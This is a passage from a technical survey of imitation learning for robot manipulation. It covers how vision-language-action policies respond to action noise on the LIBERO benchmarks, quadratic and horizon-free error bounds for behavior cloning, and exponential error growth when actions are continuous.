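The complete failure at 0.1 is harder to reconcile with these numbers. The test with increasing noise fits the uniform row, since 63.5% at 0.04 and 52.4% at 0.05 lie on a plausible curve. But uniform noise up to ±0.1 has a standard deviation of 0.058, and Gaussian noise with five times that standard deviation still left 31.4%. If both kinds of noise were independent at every step, the smaller uniform noise should not have caused complete failure. Perhaps the code holds the uniform noise across steps or scales it differently.

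Hongyin Zhang, Shuo Zhang and colleagues (2025), who developed a different method also called RobustVLA, added Gaussian noise with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 to π0's actions on LIBERO and measured success rates of 77.5%, 42.5% and 18.4%. At a noise level of 0.1, π0 failed completely in one experiment and succeeded in about three-quarters of runs in the other, so the figure from Guo and colleagues should not serve as a general threshold.

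### Training against the worst label

π0 produces actions by flow matching. During training, an expert action A and a random vector z form the mixture A_τ = τA + (1 − τ)z, where τ lies between 0 and 1. The network v receives the mixture and the observation o, and learns to predict z − A. Once trained, it can turn a random vector into an action in small steps. (In practice, A is a whole chunk of actions.)

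To the ordinary loss, Guo and colleagues add a second term with an altered expert action A + δ:

L = ‖v(A_τ, o) − (z − A)‖² + λ · max_δ ‖v(Â_τ, o) − (z − A − δ)‖²

Here Â_τ is the mixture made from A + δ, no component of δ may exceed 0.03, and λ is 1. For each batch, three steps of gradient ascent search for the δ that raises the second term most. Training then updates the network's weights to lower both terms, so the network learns to fit both the original action and the altered action it currently fits worst.

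A third term trains the policy to produce the original action when the images are changed or the instruction is reworded. A selection rule chooses the type of change, balancing those that currently raise the loss most against those rarely used in training.

The headline gain of 12.6 percentage points is relative to BYOVLA, a method that uses external models to edit distracting parts out of the images. Relative to plain π0, the average gain over the 17 perturbations is 14.0 points. The six image perturbations account for more than two-thirds of this gain, and dead pixels alone account for almost a third. On the five action perturbations, the gain is 8.8 points.

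Tests of two versions with parts removed help show where that smaller gain comes from. Worst-case action training without the input term gave 52.8% average success under action perturbations, nearly the full method's 53.3%. The input term without worst-case action training gave 48.5%, compared with π0's 44.5%. Input training alone, which doesn't alter any action labels, therefore provides almost half of the improvement on action perturbations. Its share is larger for constant bias, where it raised success from 23.0% to 37.0%.

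Guo and colleagues also tested policies on a real arm in four tasks, training with 25 demonstrations per task. They disturbed the motor calibration, the serial link to the arm, the lighting, the images and the spoken instructions. RobustVLA's success rate was 65.6 percentage points higher than π0's. On one task, increasing the number of demonstrations to 100 raised success under perturbation from 37.5% to 65.0% for π0 and from 92.5% to 95.0% for RobustVLA. These figures combine all four modalities, so they don't show how much robustness to action errors improved.

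### Altered labels add no disturbed states

If the arm executes A + δ, it reaches the state f(x, A + δ), where it needs a new action. Worst-case label training never produces that state, because it pairs the old observation o with the altered action A + δ and still takes the next example from the undisturbed demonstration.

In the one-variable system of the previous section, the demonstrations contained only x = 0 and u = 0. Altering the labels would add pairs such as x = 0 with u = 0.03 or u = −0.03. Every pair would still have x = 0, so the policy u = −kx would fit equally well for every k, and the clone could not learn from the data to correct deviations from zero.

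Guo and colleagues' altered images don't fill this gap either. They represent the same robot seen through a faulty camera, so the action stays unchanged. Training on them teaches the policy to ignore changes in the image, but recovery requires it to respond to changes in the robot's position. Pomerleau's shifted images each represented a vehicle in a different position, so he paired them with corrected steering.

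The training may still help in other ways. Guo and colleagues compare it to label smoothing, which discourages a network from fitting individual actions too exactly, and a smoother policy may make smaller mistakes just outside the demonstrations. The modest gains fit this explanation. Raising the limit on δ from 0.03 to 0.06 left average success under action perturbations unchanged at 53.2%. At the noise level where π0 failed completely, the whole method raised success by only 8.7 points.

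Hongyin Zhang and colleagues collect disturbed states by training with reinforcement learning on rollouts with noise in the observations and actions. They penalize sensitivity to small changes in the input and large changes in the policy's behavior between updates. Their policy succeeded in 88.5% of runs at a noise level of 0.1, 53.1% at 0.2 and 22.7% at 0.3. OpenVLA-OFT, the best of the imitation-trained models they compared, reached 87.4%, 52.3% and 20.7% at the same levels.

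Visiting disturbed states does not guarantee a large improvement, though there may have been little room to improve. At noise of 0.3, eight of the nine policies in this comparison scored between 18% and 23%. This could mean that all of them recover badly, or that almost no controller can perform well under noise this strong. We can't tell which is true because the comparison includes neither an expert nor a clean baseline.

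### LIBERO-MOR and a different ranking

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models under 22 perturbations at three severity levels, on LIBERO's 40 tasks with five random seeds each. With 200 clean runs per model, this makes 93,800 rollouts. The paper's main measure is a model's success rate under perturbation divided by its clean success rate. Averaged over the seven models, this ratio was 60.8% for action perturbations, the second highest of the five categories. It was 73.8% for environment, 56.4% for language, 55.4% for vision and 54.0% for proprioception (the robot's readings of its own body).

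The action category contains three perturbations. Policies kept 47.7% of their clean success rate when actions were delayed by one, three or five steps, and 70.2% when commands were dropped with a probability of 5%, 10% or 20%. They kept about 65% under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1, a figure calculated from the average for the whole category.

Delay may hurt performance more than dropped commands do because the simulator replaces a dropped command with zero, which briefly halts the arm but never sends it the wrong way. A five-step delay, a quarter of a second at LIBERO's usual 20 commands a second, makes the arm overshoot.

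The individual results raise a problem with the clean baseline. The table gives success rates in percent for six of the seven models.

| Model | Clean | Light image compression | Noise 0.01 | Noise 0.05 | Noise 0.1 | Delay of 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0 | 74.5 | 73.0 | 73.5 | 68.5 | 35.0 |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5 | 64.5 | 66.0 | 68.0 | 64.0 | 42.5 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 95.0 | 61.5 | 62.5 | 61.0 | 55.5 | 21.0 |
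| AVA-VLA | 95.0 | 61.0 | 57.0 | 54.0 | 48.5 | 23.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5 | 70.0 | 63.5 | 59.0 | 51.0 | 14.5 |
| UniVLA | 79.0 | 50.5 | 51.5 | 50.0 | 44.5 | 15.5 |

The light compression is JPEG at quality 90, which a person would barely notice. Every model in the table still lost more than 20 points under it, about as much as under action noise of 0.01. The two changes are unlikely to do such similar damage independently. π0.5 also succeeded in 75.5% of runs with one irrelevant object in the scene and 93.0% with five, a difference too large to be chance with 200 runs per figure. The clean runs probably differed from many of the perturbed ones in some way besides the perturbations.

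If so, light compression is a better baseline than the clean runs for judging action noise. Against that baseline, π0.5 loses about 6 points with noise of 0.1 and OpenVLA-OFT loses 19, while TBD-VLA shows no clear loss. Even against this lower baseline, every model loses between 22 and 56 points with the five-step delay.

### Why the rankings disagree

Guo and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both use LIBERO, but they mostly perturb actions in different ways. Only Guo and colleagues test constant bias, the most damaging action perturbation for π0, and their Gaussian noise is three times as strong as the strongest in LIBERO-MOR. Chen and colleagues test delay and dropped commands, which Guo and colleagues leave out. Without dropped commands, Chen and colleagues' action average would fall from 60.8% to about 56%, about the same as their averages for language and vision.

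The severity levels also differ, because Guo and colleagues' table uses one fairly strong setting for each perturbation, while the LIBERO-MOR averages include mild settings. The choice of models also matters, because Guo and colleagues' ranking is based mainly on π0, which LIBERO-MOR does not include. Some other LIBERO-MOR categories also contain failures specific to a few models. For example, adding an irrelevant clause to the instruction reduced the success rates of OpenVLA-OFT and AVA-VLA to almost zero, but the other five models kept most of their success at the mildest level.

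The low score for proprioception is doubtful. In LIBERO-MOR, noise of 5 cm and 15 degrees in the reported gripper pose reduced OpenVLA-OFT's score to 11.5%. Cui and colleagues found almost no loss in the same model with noise of up to 5 cm and 8 degrees, apparently because it locates the arm through its cameras. When they instead added noise to the controller's own estimate of the pose, 2 cm lowered success from 96.0% to 47.0%, because the arm then made real movement errors. If the noise in LIBERO-MOR also reached the controller, the low proprioception score is partly due to action errors.

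Neither ranking is therefore strong evidence about actions in general. The effects of bias and delay are better evidence for a narrower claim, that errors which persist or arrive late do more damage than independent errors of similar size.

### Starting from an unfamiliar position

Changing the arm's starting position tests more directly than action noise whether a policy can act in unfamiliar states, because it leaves every command intact. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied random offsets of 0.1 to 0.5 radians to the arm's initial joint angles. π0's success rate fell from 94.2% to 6.6%, and OpenVLA-OFT's fell from 97.1% to 37.2%. UniVLA did best, with a drop from 95.2% to 50.3%.

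This comparison includes no expert, but UniVLA's result shows that at least about half of the altered starts were solvable. The π0 model failed on most of these, although it was the most robust of the models that Guo and colleagues compared. A good average over many perturbations therefore does not guarantee that a policy can cope with an unfamiliar arm position.

Reinforcement learning did not help with the altered starts. RIPT-VLA, which learns from success or failure in the simulator, scored 36.7% from them. Such training adds useful recovery data only if its runs reach positions similar to those starts.

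Fei and colleagues then generated more than 20,000 successful trajectories under varied conditions and trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT further on them. On their final benchmark, the extra training raised success with changed camera viewpoints from 55.6% to 92.8%. It raised success with changed starting positions of the arm only from 21.7% to 30.3%, so the policy still failed in most of those trials.

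### An earlier comparison that included the expert

In *A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation*, Drolet, Stepputtis and colleagues (2024) tested the expert under the same noise as the learned policies, which was possible because the expert is a program that uses feedback. In their simulation, two robot arms fit a part with four holes over four pegs, with about a millimeter of clearance. The noise rescales, shifts and rotates both actions and observations.

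The table gives standardized rewards, in which a correct insertion counts most. The learners were trained on 200 demonstrations, except with DAgger, where the expert instead gives the correct action for states the learner reaches.

| Method | No noise | Low noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 0.43 | −0.05 | −0.55 |
| Implicit behavior cloning | 0.40 | −1.35 | −2.46 |
| DAgger | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
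| GAIL | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| ACT | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Diffusion policy | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Expert | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The expert's reward did not change, so the noise had not made the task noticeably harder for a good controller. In this case, the drops in reward for behavior cloning and its implicit variant, which scores candidate actions and picks the best, are therefore failures of imitation. These policies failed even though the noise was also present during training. More demonstrations helped behavior cloning, which scored −2.43 with 50 and −0.55 with 200 under high noise.

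The other four methods lost almost no performance. Two of them, DAgger and GAIL, interact with the environment during training. GAIL trains a policy until a classifier can no longer tell its behavior from the expert's. The other two, ACT and diffusion policy, learn only from recordings, but they take in several past observations and predict several actions at once. Drolet and colleagues report that adding both features to ordinary behavior cloning can improve its performance under noise. They added the two features together, and the noise affected observations as well as actions, so their result doesn't show that predicting several actions at once caused the improvement by itself.

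## How mistakes add up over time when actions are discrete

Benchmarks measure a policy's loss on tasks of a fixed length, so we learn little from them about how the loss grows as tasks get longer. This growth is easiest to calculate when the policy chooses from a finite list of actions, such as left, right, down and hold for the peg-placing arm. Each action then either matches the expert's or counts as one mistake. Chess moves and the words a language model produces also come from finite lists.

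### The quadratic bound

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that the extra cost of behavior cloning can grow with the square of the horizon. Suppose the expert is deterministic and each step costs between 0 and 1. Let ε_t be the probability that the learned policy picks a wrong action at step t of an expert run, and let ε be the average of ε_t over the T steps.

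1. Until its first mistake, the policy has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in a state that the expert visits. The probability that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most ε_t.
2. After the first mistake, the on-expert error guarantees nothing. At worst the policy loses the current step and all later ones, which makes T − t + 1 steps.
3. Multiplying and adding over all steps gives

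extra cost ≤ Σ_t ε_t · (T − t + 1) ≤ T · Σ_t ε_t = T²ε

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the policy makes 0.1 mistakes per run on average if its mistakes do not lead to others. If each mistake ruins the rest of the run and mistakes are equally likely at every step, the middle expression comes to 0.001 × 5,050, or about 5 lost steps, which is fifty times as many.

The full bound, T²ε = 10, covers the worst case, in which mistakes come at the first step. A policy that errs at the first step in 10% of runs, and never at any other step of an expert run, has an average error of 0.001. Each failed run can lose all 100 steps, so the policy can lose an average of 10 steps per run. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) cites an example with a total cost of (1 − εT) · J(π\*) + T²ε, where J(π\*) is the expert's cost. This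 matches a policy that fails completely in a share εT of its runs and does as well as the expert in the rest.

### Two tasks with quadratic growth

In the simplest bad case, a wrong action makes the gripper drop the peg, which rolls off the table. Step t is lost if the policy has made at least one mistake by then. If the policy has probability ε of making a mistake at each step, the expected number of lost steps out of T is Σ_t [1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ], which is about 4.9 for ε = 0.001 and T = 100.

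*Imitation Learning* (Vodrahalli, 2017), a set of course notes, describes a less obvious case, a button game. Each round shows a picture of a 0 or a 1, and the player presses button 0 or button 1. In the first round, the correct button matches the picture. After that, the correct button is 1 if the picture differs from the previous correct button, and 0 if they are the same. The game never shows whether a press was correct.

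An expert who makes no mistakes can compare the picture with its own last press, and a cloned policy learns this rule. After one slip, however, the last press is wrong, so the rule gives the wrong button in every round until a second slip happens to cancel the first. The policy is therefore wrong in round t whenever it has slipped an odd number of times, which has probability [1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵗ] / 2. Summing over all rounds gives a formula that Ross and colleagues attribute to Kääriäinen, who derived it for sequence prediction:

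T/2 + 1/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)] / (4ε)

The table shows the expected number of lost steps for ε = 0.001.

| Steps T | Mistakes do not spread | Button game | Dropped peg | Bound T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 17.7 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 400 | 0.4 | 62.5 | 70.5 | 160 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 284 | 368 | 1,000 |

Doubling the horizon T from 100 to 200 almost quadruples the loss in both tasks. The loss grows more slowly at longer horizons, because many runs have already failed and a run cannot lose more than T steps.

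For most tasks, T² is too pessimistic. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, recommends reading T as the time over which one mistake can propagate, which may be much shorter than the task. Suppose a 1,000-step task consists of 100 insertions of 10 steps each, and a mistake in one insertion doesn't affect the next. The bound for one insertion is 10² × 0.001 = 0.1, so the bound for the whole task is 10 lost steps instead of 1,000.

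### Recoverability

Even when a task has no fresh starts, the expert may be able to undo a mistake. Let Q\*(x, a) be the total remaining cost of taking action a in state x and then leaving every later action to the expert. Ross and colleagues assume a number u such that

Q\*(x, a) − Q\*(x, π\*(x)) ≤ u

for every action and every state that the learned policy reaches. This u is the k of the Goldilocks regime, the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert then takes over. A task is recoverable if u stays small as the horizon grows.

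To see what this buys, let J_t be the expected cost when the learned policy takes the first t steps and the expert takes the rest. J_0 is then the expert's cost and J_T the learned policy's. J_t and J_{t−1} differ only in who chooses the action at step t. If the two choices agree, the difference is zero, and otherwise it is at most u. Adding up the differences gives

J_T − J_0 = Σ_t (J_t − J_{t−1}) ≤ u · T · ε_L

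where ε_L is the learned policy's average mistake rate in the states that it reaches itself. If neither u nor ε_L grows with T, the extra cost grows only linearly.

Mistakes made while carrying the peg across the table are recoverable. If the arm steps 1 mm left instead of going straight, the expert steps back to the right, and the mistake adds one or two steps. With u = 2, ε_L = 0.001 and T = 100, the extra cost is at most 0.2, and doubling the horizon only doubles this bound. Ross and colleagues also cover experts that recover gradually. If the effect of a mistake shrinks by a factor of e^(−δ) per step under the expert's control, u is of order 1 / (1 − e^(−δ)). An expert that halves the effect at every step has a u of about 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2.

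Judah, Fern and colleagues (2014) point out in *Active Imitation Learning* that a bicycle can reach a state from which no action can prevent a crash. If every step after the crash counts as lost, u can be as large as T, and the bound u · T · ε_L becomes quadratic in T again.

If an expert needs ten steps to free a jammed peg, total error still grows linearly with the length of the task, but by a larger factor than if recovery were immediate. The corrections for distribution mismatch that Spencer and colleagues propose, however, rely on recovery within a single step, which they call "often a very strong requirement".

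Behavior cloning trains the policy to lower ε, the error rate in the expert's states, but the linear bound depends on ε_L, the error rate in the learned policy's states. The linear bound also measures the consequences of each mistake as if the expert took over afterward, whereas the quadratic bound accounts for the learned policy continuing to act. In the Goldilocks regime, ε_L is at most C · ε. Without a limit on the density ratio, ε_L can be far larger than ε.

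In the button game, an expert who knows every correct button could take over after any slip and lose nothing further, so u = 1. The cloned policy still loses 4.7 rounds out of 100, even though its mistake rate after a correct press is only 0.1%. Recoverability therefore describes what the expert could do after a mistake, but the policy still has to learn to do it. Methods such as DAgger address this by having the expert label the states that the learner reaches.

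### Counting failed runs instead of wrong steps

The quadratic bound takes the error per step as given. The result is much more favorable when measured by how many demonstrations the learner needs. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that behavior cloning with the log loss can reach a given performance with a number of demonstrations that does not depend on the horizon. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the theorems and builds on them.

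A special case needs only a short calculation. Suppose the expert is deterministic and the learner must choose among a finite set Π of deterministic policies, one of which is the expert's. A policy that contradicts any recorded action gives that action a probability of 0, so its log loss is infinite and training rejects it. Now take a policy that departs from the expert somewhere in a share p of expert runs. It survives n demonstrations with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that any such policy survives is at most |Π| · (1 − p)ⁿ, and this falls below a chosen δ once

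p ≥ ln(|Π| / δ) / n

With a million candidate policies, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 demonstrations, the right side is about 0.017, so the learner has a 95% chance of learning a policy that copies at least 98.3% of expert runs from start to finish. This calculation doesn't depend on the run length T. A policy has more chances to make a mistake in a longer run, but the demonstrations are longer too, so a bad policy is more likely to disagree with one of them.

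When policies choose actions at random, a demonstration may not clearly contradict a policy, so the theorem compares the probabilities of whole runs. The probability of a run τ also depends on the starting state and on how the environment responds to each action, but those factors are the same for every policy. Minimizing the log loss over all demonstrations therefore selects the policy that makes the whole recorded runs most probable. This is maximum likelihood estimation, and statisticians have long known how fast its estimates approach the truth.

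They measure the remaining gap with the Hellinger distance. For two distributions P and Q over runs, its square is

D²(P, Q) = ½ · Σ_τ (√P(τ) − √Q(τ))²

D² is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no run is possible under both. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy that minimizes the log loss satisfies D² ≤ c · ln(|Π| / δ) / n, where c is a constant.

What remains is to translate the distance into performance. Let R be the largest total reward that a run can earn, with 0 as the smallest. Then the learned policy's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

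- c · R · D² if the expert is deterministic,
- c · R · (D + D²) if the expert is stochastic.

Because of the term D, a stochastic expert takes many more demonstrations to copy. Leaving constants aside, 1,000 demonstrations in the example above limit the loss on a success-or-failure task to about 0.017 for a deterministic expert and 0.13 for a stochastic one. With 10,000 demonstrations, these limits fall to about 0.002 and 0.04.

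The gap arises because a single demonstration can rule out a wrong copy of a deterministic expert, whereas copying a random expert requires estimating probabilities. Suppose the expert passes a clamp on the left half the time and the learned policy does so 60% of the time. The squared Hellinger distance between them is about 0.005, so it takes many demonstrations to detect the difference. Yet if passing on the right earns a reward of 1 and passing on the left earns nothing, the policy's expected reward is 0.1 lower than the expert's.

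### Why both results hold

In 1,000 expert runs of 100 steps each, a learned policy with an error rate of ε = 0.001 chooses a different action from the expert in 100 of the 100,000 steps. If all 100 errors fall within a single run, the policy copies the other 99.9% of runs perfectly, and its average loss is at most 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 steps. If the errors instead fall at the start of 100 different runs, the average loss could reach 10 steps.

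The error per step is the same in both cases, so a bound based on it has to allow for the second case. Foster and colleagues' analysis starts from the share of whole runs that the policy fails to copy. That share can still be as large as T · ε, and each failed run can contain mistakes at up to T steps, which gives T²ε again. The newer theorem therefore doesn't contradict the older one. It adds that n demonstrations directly limit the share of failed runs, however long the runs are.

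The guarantee has conditions, and some of them let the horizon return:

- The total reward must not grow with the horizon. This holds if a run simply succeeds or fails. If every step can earn a reward of 1, then R = T and the possible loss grows linearly.
- The set of candidate policies must not grow with the horizon either. A learner that picks a separate policy for each step, from K options each time, has ln |Π| = T · ln K. If R = T as well, the bound is quadratic again.
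- The set must contain the expert's policy.
- The policy must run in the environment of the demonstrations, which again excludes action noise that first appears at deployment.

Foster and colleagues also showed that, under these conditions, no method can do fundamentally better in the worst case, even if it can query the expert during training. Querying the expert can still make particular tasks easier.

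### When the learner cannot represent the expert

On real robots, the expert's policy is often not among the candidate policies. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) attributes this to differences in perception and body between robots and people. For example, an operator may see the peg slip in the gripper when the robot's camera does not show it. A policy that relies on the camera then cannot always match the operator's reaction, so its error per step stays above zero no matter how many demonstrations there are.

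*To Distill or Decide?* (2025) provides evidence that the learner's inability to represent the expert matters more than a shortage of data. In its experiments, the learner saw only part of the state. The loss from behavior cloning, divided by both the horizon and the error in predicting actions, rose strongly with the horizon. If mistakes had merely added up, this ratio would have stayed flat. It rose less for DAgger, probably because the expert could recover from the learner's mistakes. Foster and colleagues had found little dependence on the horizon in similar tasks where the learner could represent the expert. The two sets of experiments may have differed in other ways, but the comparison fits the theory well.

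A driving game that Bagnell describes may be another example. A linear policy, which chose the steering angle from the screen image, had almost the same error on held-out data as on its training data. But it fell off the track three or four times per lap, and no amount of additional demonstration fixed this. A linear policy could drive adequately, because the same kind of policy almost stopped falling once the expert corrected it in the states it reached. But it probably couldn't reproduce every steering movement of the human driver, and if so, the horizon-free guarantee did not apply.

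Sriraman and colleagues prove that if the demonstrator makes random errors at a rate of about 1/T or more, where T is the horizon, the number of demonstrations needed to match an error-free expert from recordings alone can grow exponentially with T.

### Why the argument fails for continuous actions

Every calculation so far assumes that the learned policy chooses exactly the expert's action with high probability. This is a reasonable aim when there are only four actions, but it is hopeless when the command is continuous. If the expert moves the gripper 1 mm and the policy moves it 1.001 mm, that counts as a mistake, and the policy will make one at practically every step. With ε = 1, the bound T²ε exceeds the largest possible cost, so it guarantees nothing.

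The Hellinger distance doesn't help when actions are continuous. If the expert and the learned policy are both deterministic and always differ slightly, no run is possible under both, so D² = 1 however small the difference. D² is also 1 if the learned policy adds Gaussian noise to its action, because it then gives any exact action a probability of zero. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that in this setting a learner cannot in general get close to a deterministic expert in either Hellinger or total variation distance. The theorem of Foster and colleagues still holds, but its bound is no smaller than the total reward the policy could lose.

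The obstacle is that the expert's actions are exact. If the expert's and the learned policy's commands both contain Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and the learned policy has an average error of e, the two distributions overlap. The squared Hellinger distance between them over T steps is then 1 − exp(−T · e² / (8σ²)). For e = 0.1 mm, σ = 1 mm and T = 100, it is about 0.12, which is small enough to be useful. With σ = 0.1 mm, it is almost 1.

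Dividing the commands into bins makes exact matches possible again but introduces a rounding error. With 256 equal bins between −1 and 1, the center of a bin can differ from the expert's command by up to 0.004, or about 0.03 mm per step for a LIBERO arm. A policy that picks the right bin every time still makes this error, and the discrete theory does not account for it. Its effect depends on whether the arm and the policy shrink or enlarge small deviations, and Simchowitz and colleagues show that the deviations can grow exponentially.

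## Why errors can grow exponentially when actions are continuous

Counting mistakes is useless when commands are continuous, so one has to track how the size of each error changes over the rest of the run. Incremental stability is the standard property for this in control theory.

### Two runs of the same system

Run the same system twice. One run starts in state x₁ and receives the actions u₁, u₂, and so on, while the other starts in y₁ and receives v₁, v₂, and so on. Simchowitz and colleagues call the system exponentially incrementally input-to-state stable if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ between 0 and 1 such that any two such runs satisfy

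‖x_{t+1} − y_{t+1}‖ ≤ C ρᵗ ‖x₁ − y₁‖ + Σ_{k=1}^{t} C ρ^{t−k} ‖u_k − v_k‖

The left side is the distance between the two runs after t steps. The first term on the right limits how much of the difference between the starting states remains. That difference may at first grow by a factor of up to C, but its limit shrinks by a factor of ρ at every step. With C = 2 and ρ = 0.9, a starting difference of 1 mm could grow to 1.8 mm after one step, but less than 0.1 mm remains after 29 steps. The sum limits the effect of differences in the actions in the same way. A difference at step k can change the next state by at most C times its size, and by step t this effect has faded by a further factor of ρ^{t−k}.

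The inequality can describe two different things. Applied to the dynamics f alone, it means that two robots playing the same fixed list of commands end up in nearly the same state, wherever they started. Such a system is *open-loop stable*. It can also describe the loop formed by f and a policy π,

x' = f(x, π(x) + w)

where the inputs are disturbances w added to the policy's action. If this loop satisfies the inequality, it is *closed-loop stable*.

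### The bound on action noise

In the closed loop, w is action noise. Suppose the expert performs the task twice from the same starting state, once undisturbed and once with noise of size at most σ at every step. The first term is then zero, and the sum becomes a geometric series:

deviation ≤ Cσ (1 + ρ + ρ² + …) = Cσ / (1 − ρ)

With C = 2, ρ = 0.9 and σ = 0.05, the deviation is at most 2 × 0.05 / 0.1 = 1.0. This bound is twenty times the noise limit, but it does not depend on the length of the task. The limit σ applies to the length of the whole noise vector, which can reach about 0.13 if each of seven action components can be off by 0.05.

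A constant error can reach this limit, as it did for the expert in the earlier one-variable example, where C = 1 and ρ = 0.5. Independent errors typically cause smaller deviations. For example, in a one-variable system with C = 1 and ρ = 0.9, a constant error of σ eventually causes a deviation of 10σ, while independent errors with standard deviation σ cause a typical deviation of 2.3σ.

### A stable expert with an unstable copy

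The bound above concerns the expert. For the learned policy, write its action as the expert's action plus the policy error e(x):

x' = f(x, π\*(x) + e(x) + w)

Policy error thus enters the expert's loop at the same place as action noise, and the same bound would apply if e(x) stayed small everywhere. But e(x) may grow as the policy drifts away from the demonstrated states. Zhang and colleagues point out that a learned policy that destabilizes the system produces exponentially growing disturbances to the expert's loop. The stability inequality still holds, but it no longer guarantees that the deviation stays small.

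Simchowitz and colleagues use a lemma from Pfrommer and colleagues, which shows that the rollout stays within distance r of the expert's path if the policy error is at most (1 − ρ)r / C in every state within that distance. The same argument covers action noise if the policy error and the noise together stay within this limit. For C = 2, ρ = 0.9 and r = 1, the limit is 0.05, so noise of 0.05 would leave no room for policy error. With r = 2, the limit is 0.1, which leaves 0.05 for policy error, but the policy must then be that accurate in a wider region. The on-expert error measures accuracy only on the path itself.

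If the closed loop is stable under the learned policy, errors don't compound. Simchowitz and colleagues show that the execution error is at most C(2 + L) / (1 − ρ) times the on-expert error summed over the run, where L limits how fast the policy's output changes with the state. This stability is hard to ensure when f is unknown and the only data are recordings of the expert.

### What the demonstrations can and cannot guarantee

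Simchowitz and colleagues prove that this is sometimes impossible. In all their results, the expert's own loop is stable.

| Dynamics without a policy | Learned policies covered | Execution error relative to on-expert error |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | Smooth and memoryless, with any added noise independent of the state | Grows like 1.05ᵀ |
| May be unstable | All | Grows like 2ᵀ |
| May be unstable, but the demonstrations are well spread | Smooth and deterministic | Grows at most linearly in T |

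The first two rows are worst-case results. For every learning method, at least one problem in the family makes the method's error grow this fast. The proofs make no assumption about how the method uses the demonstrations, so they cover behavior cloning, offline reinforcement learning, and any other method that does not interact with the system. The results hold even if the learner is told the cost function.

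The error stops growing at a ceiling because costs are bounded, but it can get there quickly. Ignoring constants, an error that grows as 1.05ᵀ is multiplied by about 130 when T = 100 and by about 17,000 when T = 200. If the on-expert error falls in proportion to the number of demonstrations, the learner needs twice as many demonstrations for every 14 steps added to the task to keep the final error the same. If the error grows as 2ᵀ, an initial error of one in a million reaches the ceiling after about 20 steps.

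The result in the first row applies to policies that Simchowitz and colleagues call simple. A simple policy's average action varies smoothly with the state, and any randomness around that average has the same distribution in every state, as with Gaussian noise of fixed width. A weaker theorem covers smooth policies whose randomness depends on the state. Their error either grows exponentially or falls more slowly with additional data than the on-expert error does.

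### Two systems that look the same

The proof centers on a pair of systems with two state variables, p and q. The numbers below are for one value of the proof's free parameter.

- System A: p' = 1.4p + 0.6q + u_p and q' = −0.6p + 0.2q + u_q
- System B: p' = −0.9p + 0.6q + u_p and q' = 0.2q + u_q

Both systems are open-loop stable. Each has its own expert:

- Expert A: u_p = −1.4p − 0.6q and u_q = 0.6p
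- Expert B: u_p = 0.9p − 0.6q and u_q = 0

In its own system, each expert sets p to zero in one step and shrinks q by a factor of five. But in the wrong system, expert A multiplies p by −2.3 at every step, and expert B multiplies it by 2.3.

Suppose that near the origin every demonstration has p = 0. Both experts then choose u_p = −0.6q and u_q = 0, and both systems give p' = 0 and q' = 0.2q. The recordings are identical, so no method can use them to determine which system produced them.

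A smooth policy is almost linear near the origin. If it copies the demonstrations, its first action component must be close to u_p = ap − 0.6q, where the data do not determine a. Each step then multiplies p by 1.4 + a in system A and by a − 0.9 in system B.

| Choice of a | Factor in system A | Factor in system B |
|---|---|---|
| −1.4 (expert A) | 0 | −2.3 |
| −0.25 (best compromise) | 1.15 | −1.15 |
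| 0 (no response to p) | 1.4 | −0.9 |
| 0.9 (expert B) | 2.3 | 0 |

System A is stable only if a lies between −2.4 and −0.4, and system B only if a lies between −0.1 and 1.9. These ranges don't overlap, so every choice of a makes at least one of the systems unstable. Even with the best compromise, a deviation of 0.001 in p grows to about 1.1 after 50 steps.

This matters only if p becomes nonzero. In the full construction, half of the demonstrations start in a different region, where the expert has to compute a curved function of the state exactly to land on the origin. A learner with finite data gets the function slightly wrong and lands near the origin instead of on it. Action noise at deployment would have the same effect.

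A policy that always outputs zero would be safe in both systems. With zero action, System A is stable only because its variables interact. A positive p pushes q down, and a negative q then pulls p back. The expert's action −0.6q cancels that pull, which does no harm because the expert also corrects p directly. A learner that copies the −0.6q without knowing the right correction for p removes the interaction that kept the system stable. A learner that didn't copy the expert would avoid this but would have a large error on the demonstrated states.

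### The roles of unknown dynamics and smoothness

A learner that knew the dynamics could pick a value of a that stabilizes the right system. A single recorded step with nonzero p would also be enough, since the learner would see both p and the expert's correction.

A policy with memory can also gather this information during deployment. It can try one response, see what happens to p, and work out which system it is in. It could also alternate between the two experts' responses without identifying the system. One response sets p to zero, and the other, if tried first, multiplies p by at most 2.3.

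Randomness that depends on the state can replace memory. Suppose the policy picks one of the two experts' responses at random in each step. The deviation has an even chance of vanishing at each step, so after ten steps it remains in only one run in 1,024, though in those runs it grows enormously. If the loss from a deviation cannot exceed 1, an initial deviation of 0.001 never causes an average loss of more than about 0.003 at any step. Simchowitz and colleagues also describe a deterministic policy that switches between the responses in ever narrower bands as p approaches zero, but this policy is not smooth.

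These tricks work on this construction because it leaves only one thing unknown. The 2ᵀ theorem for unstable dynamics rules out all of them by using systems with many state variables. Its proof needs at least 43 state variables for T = 100.

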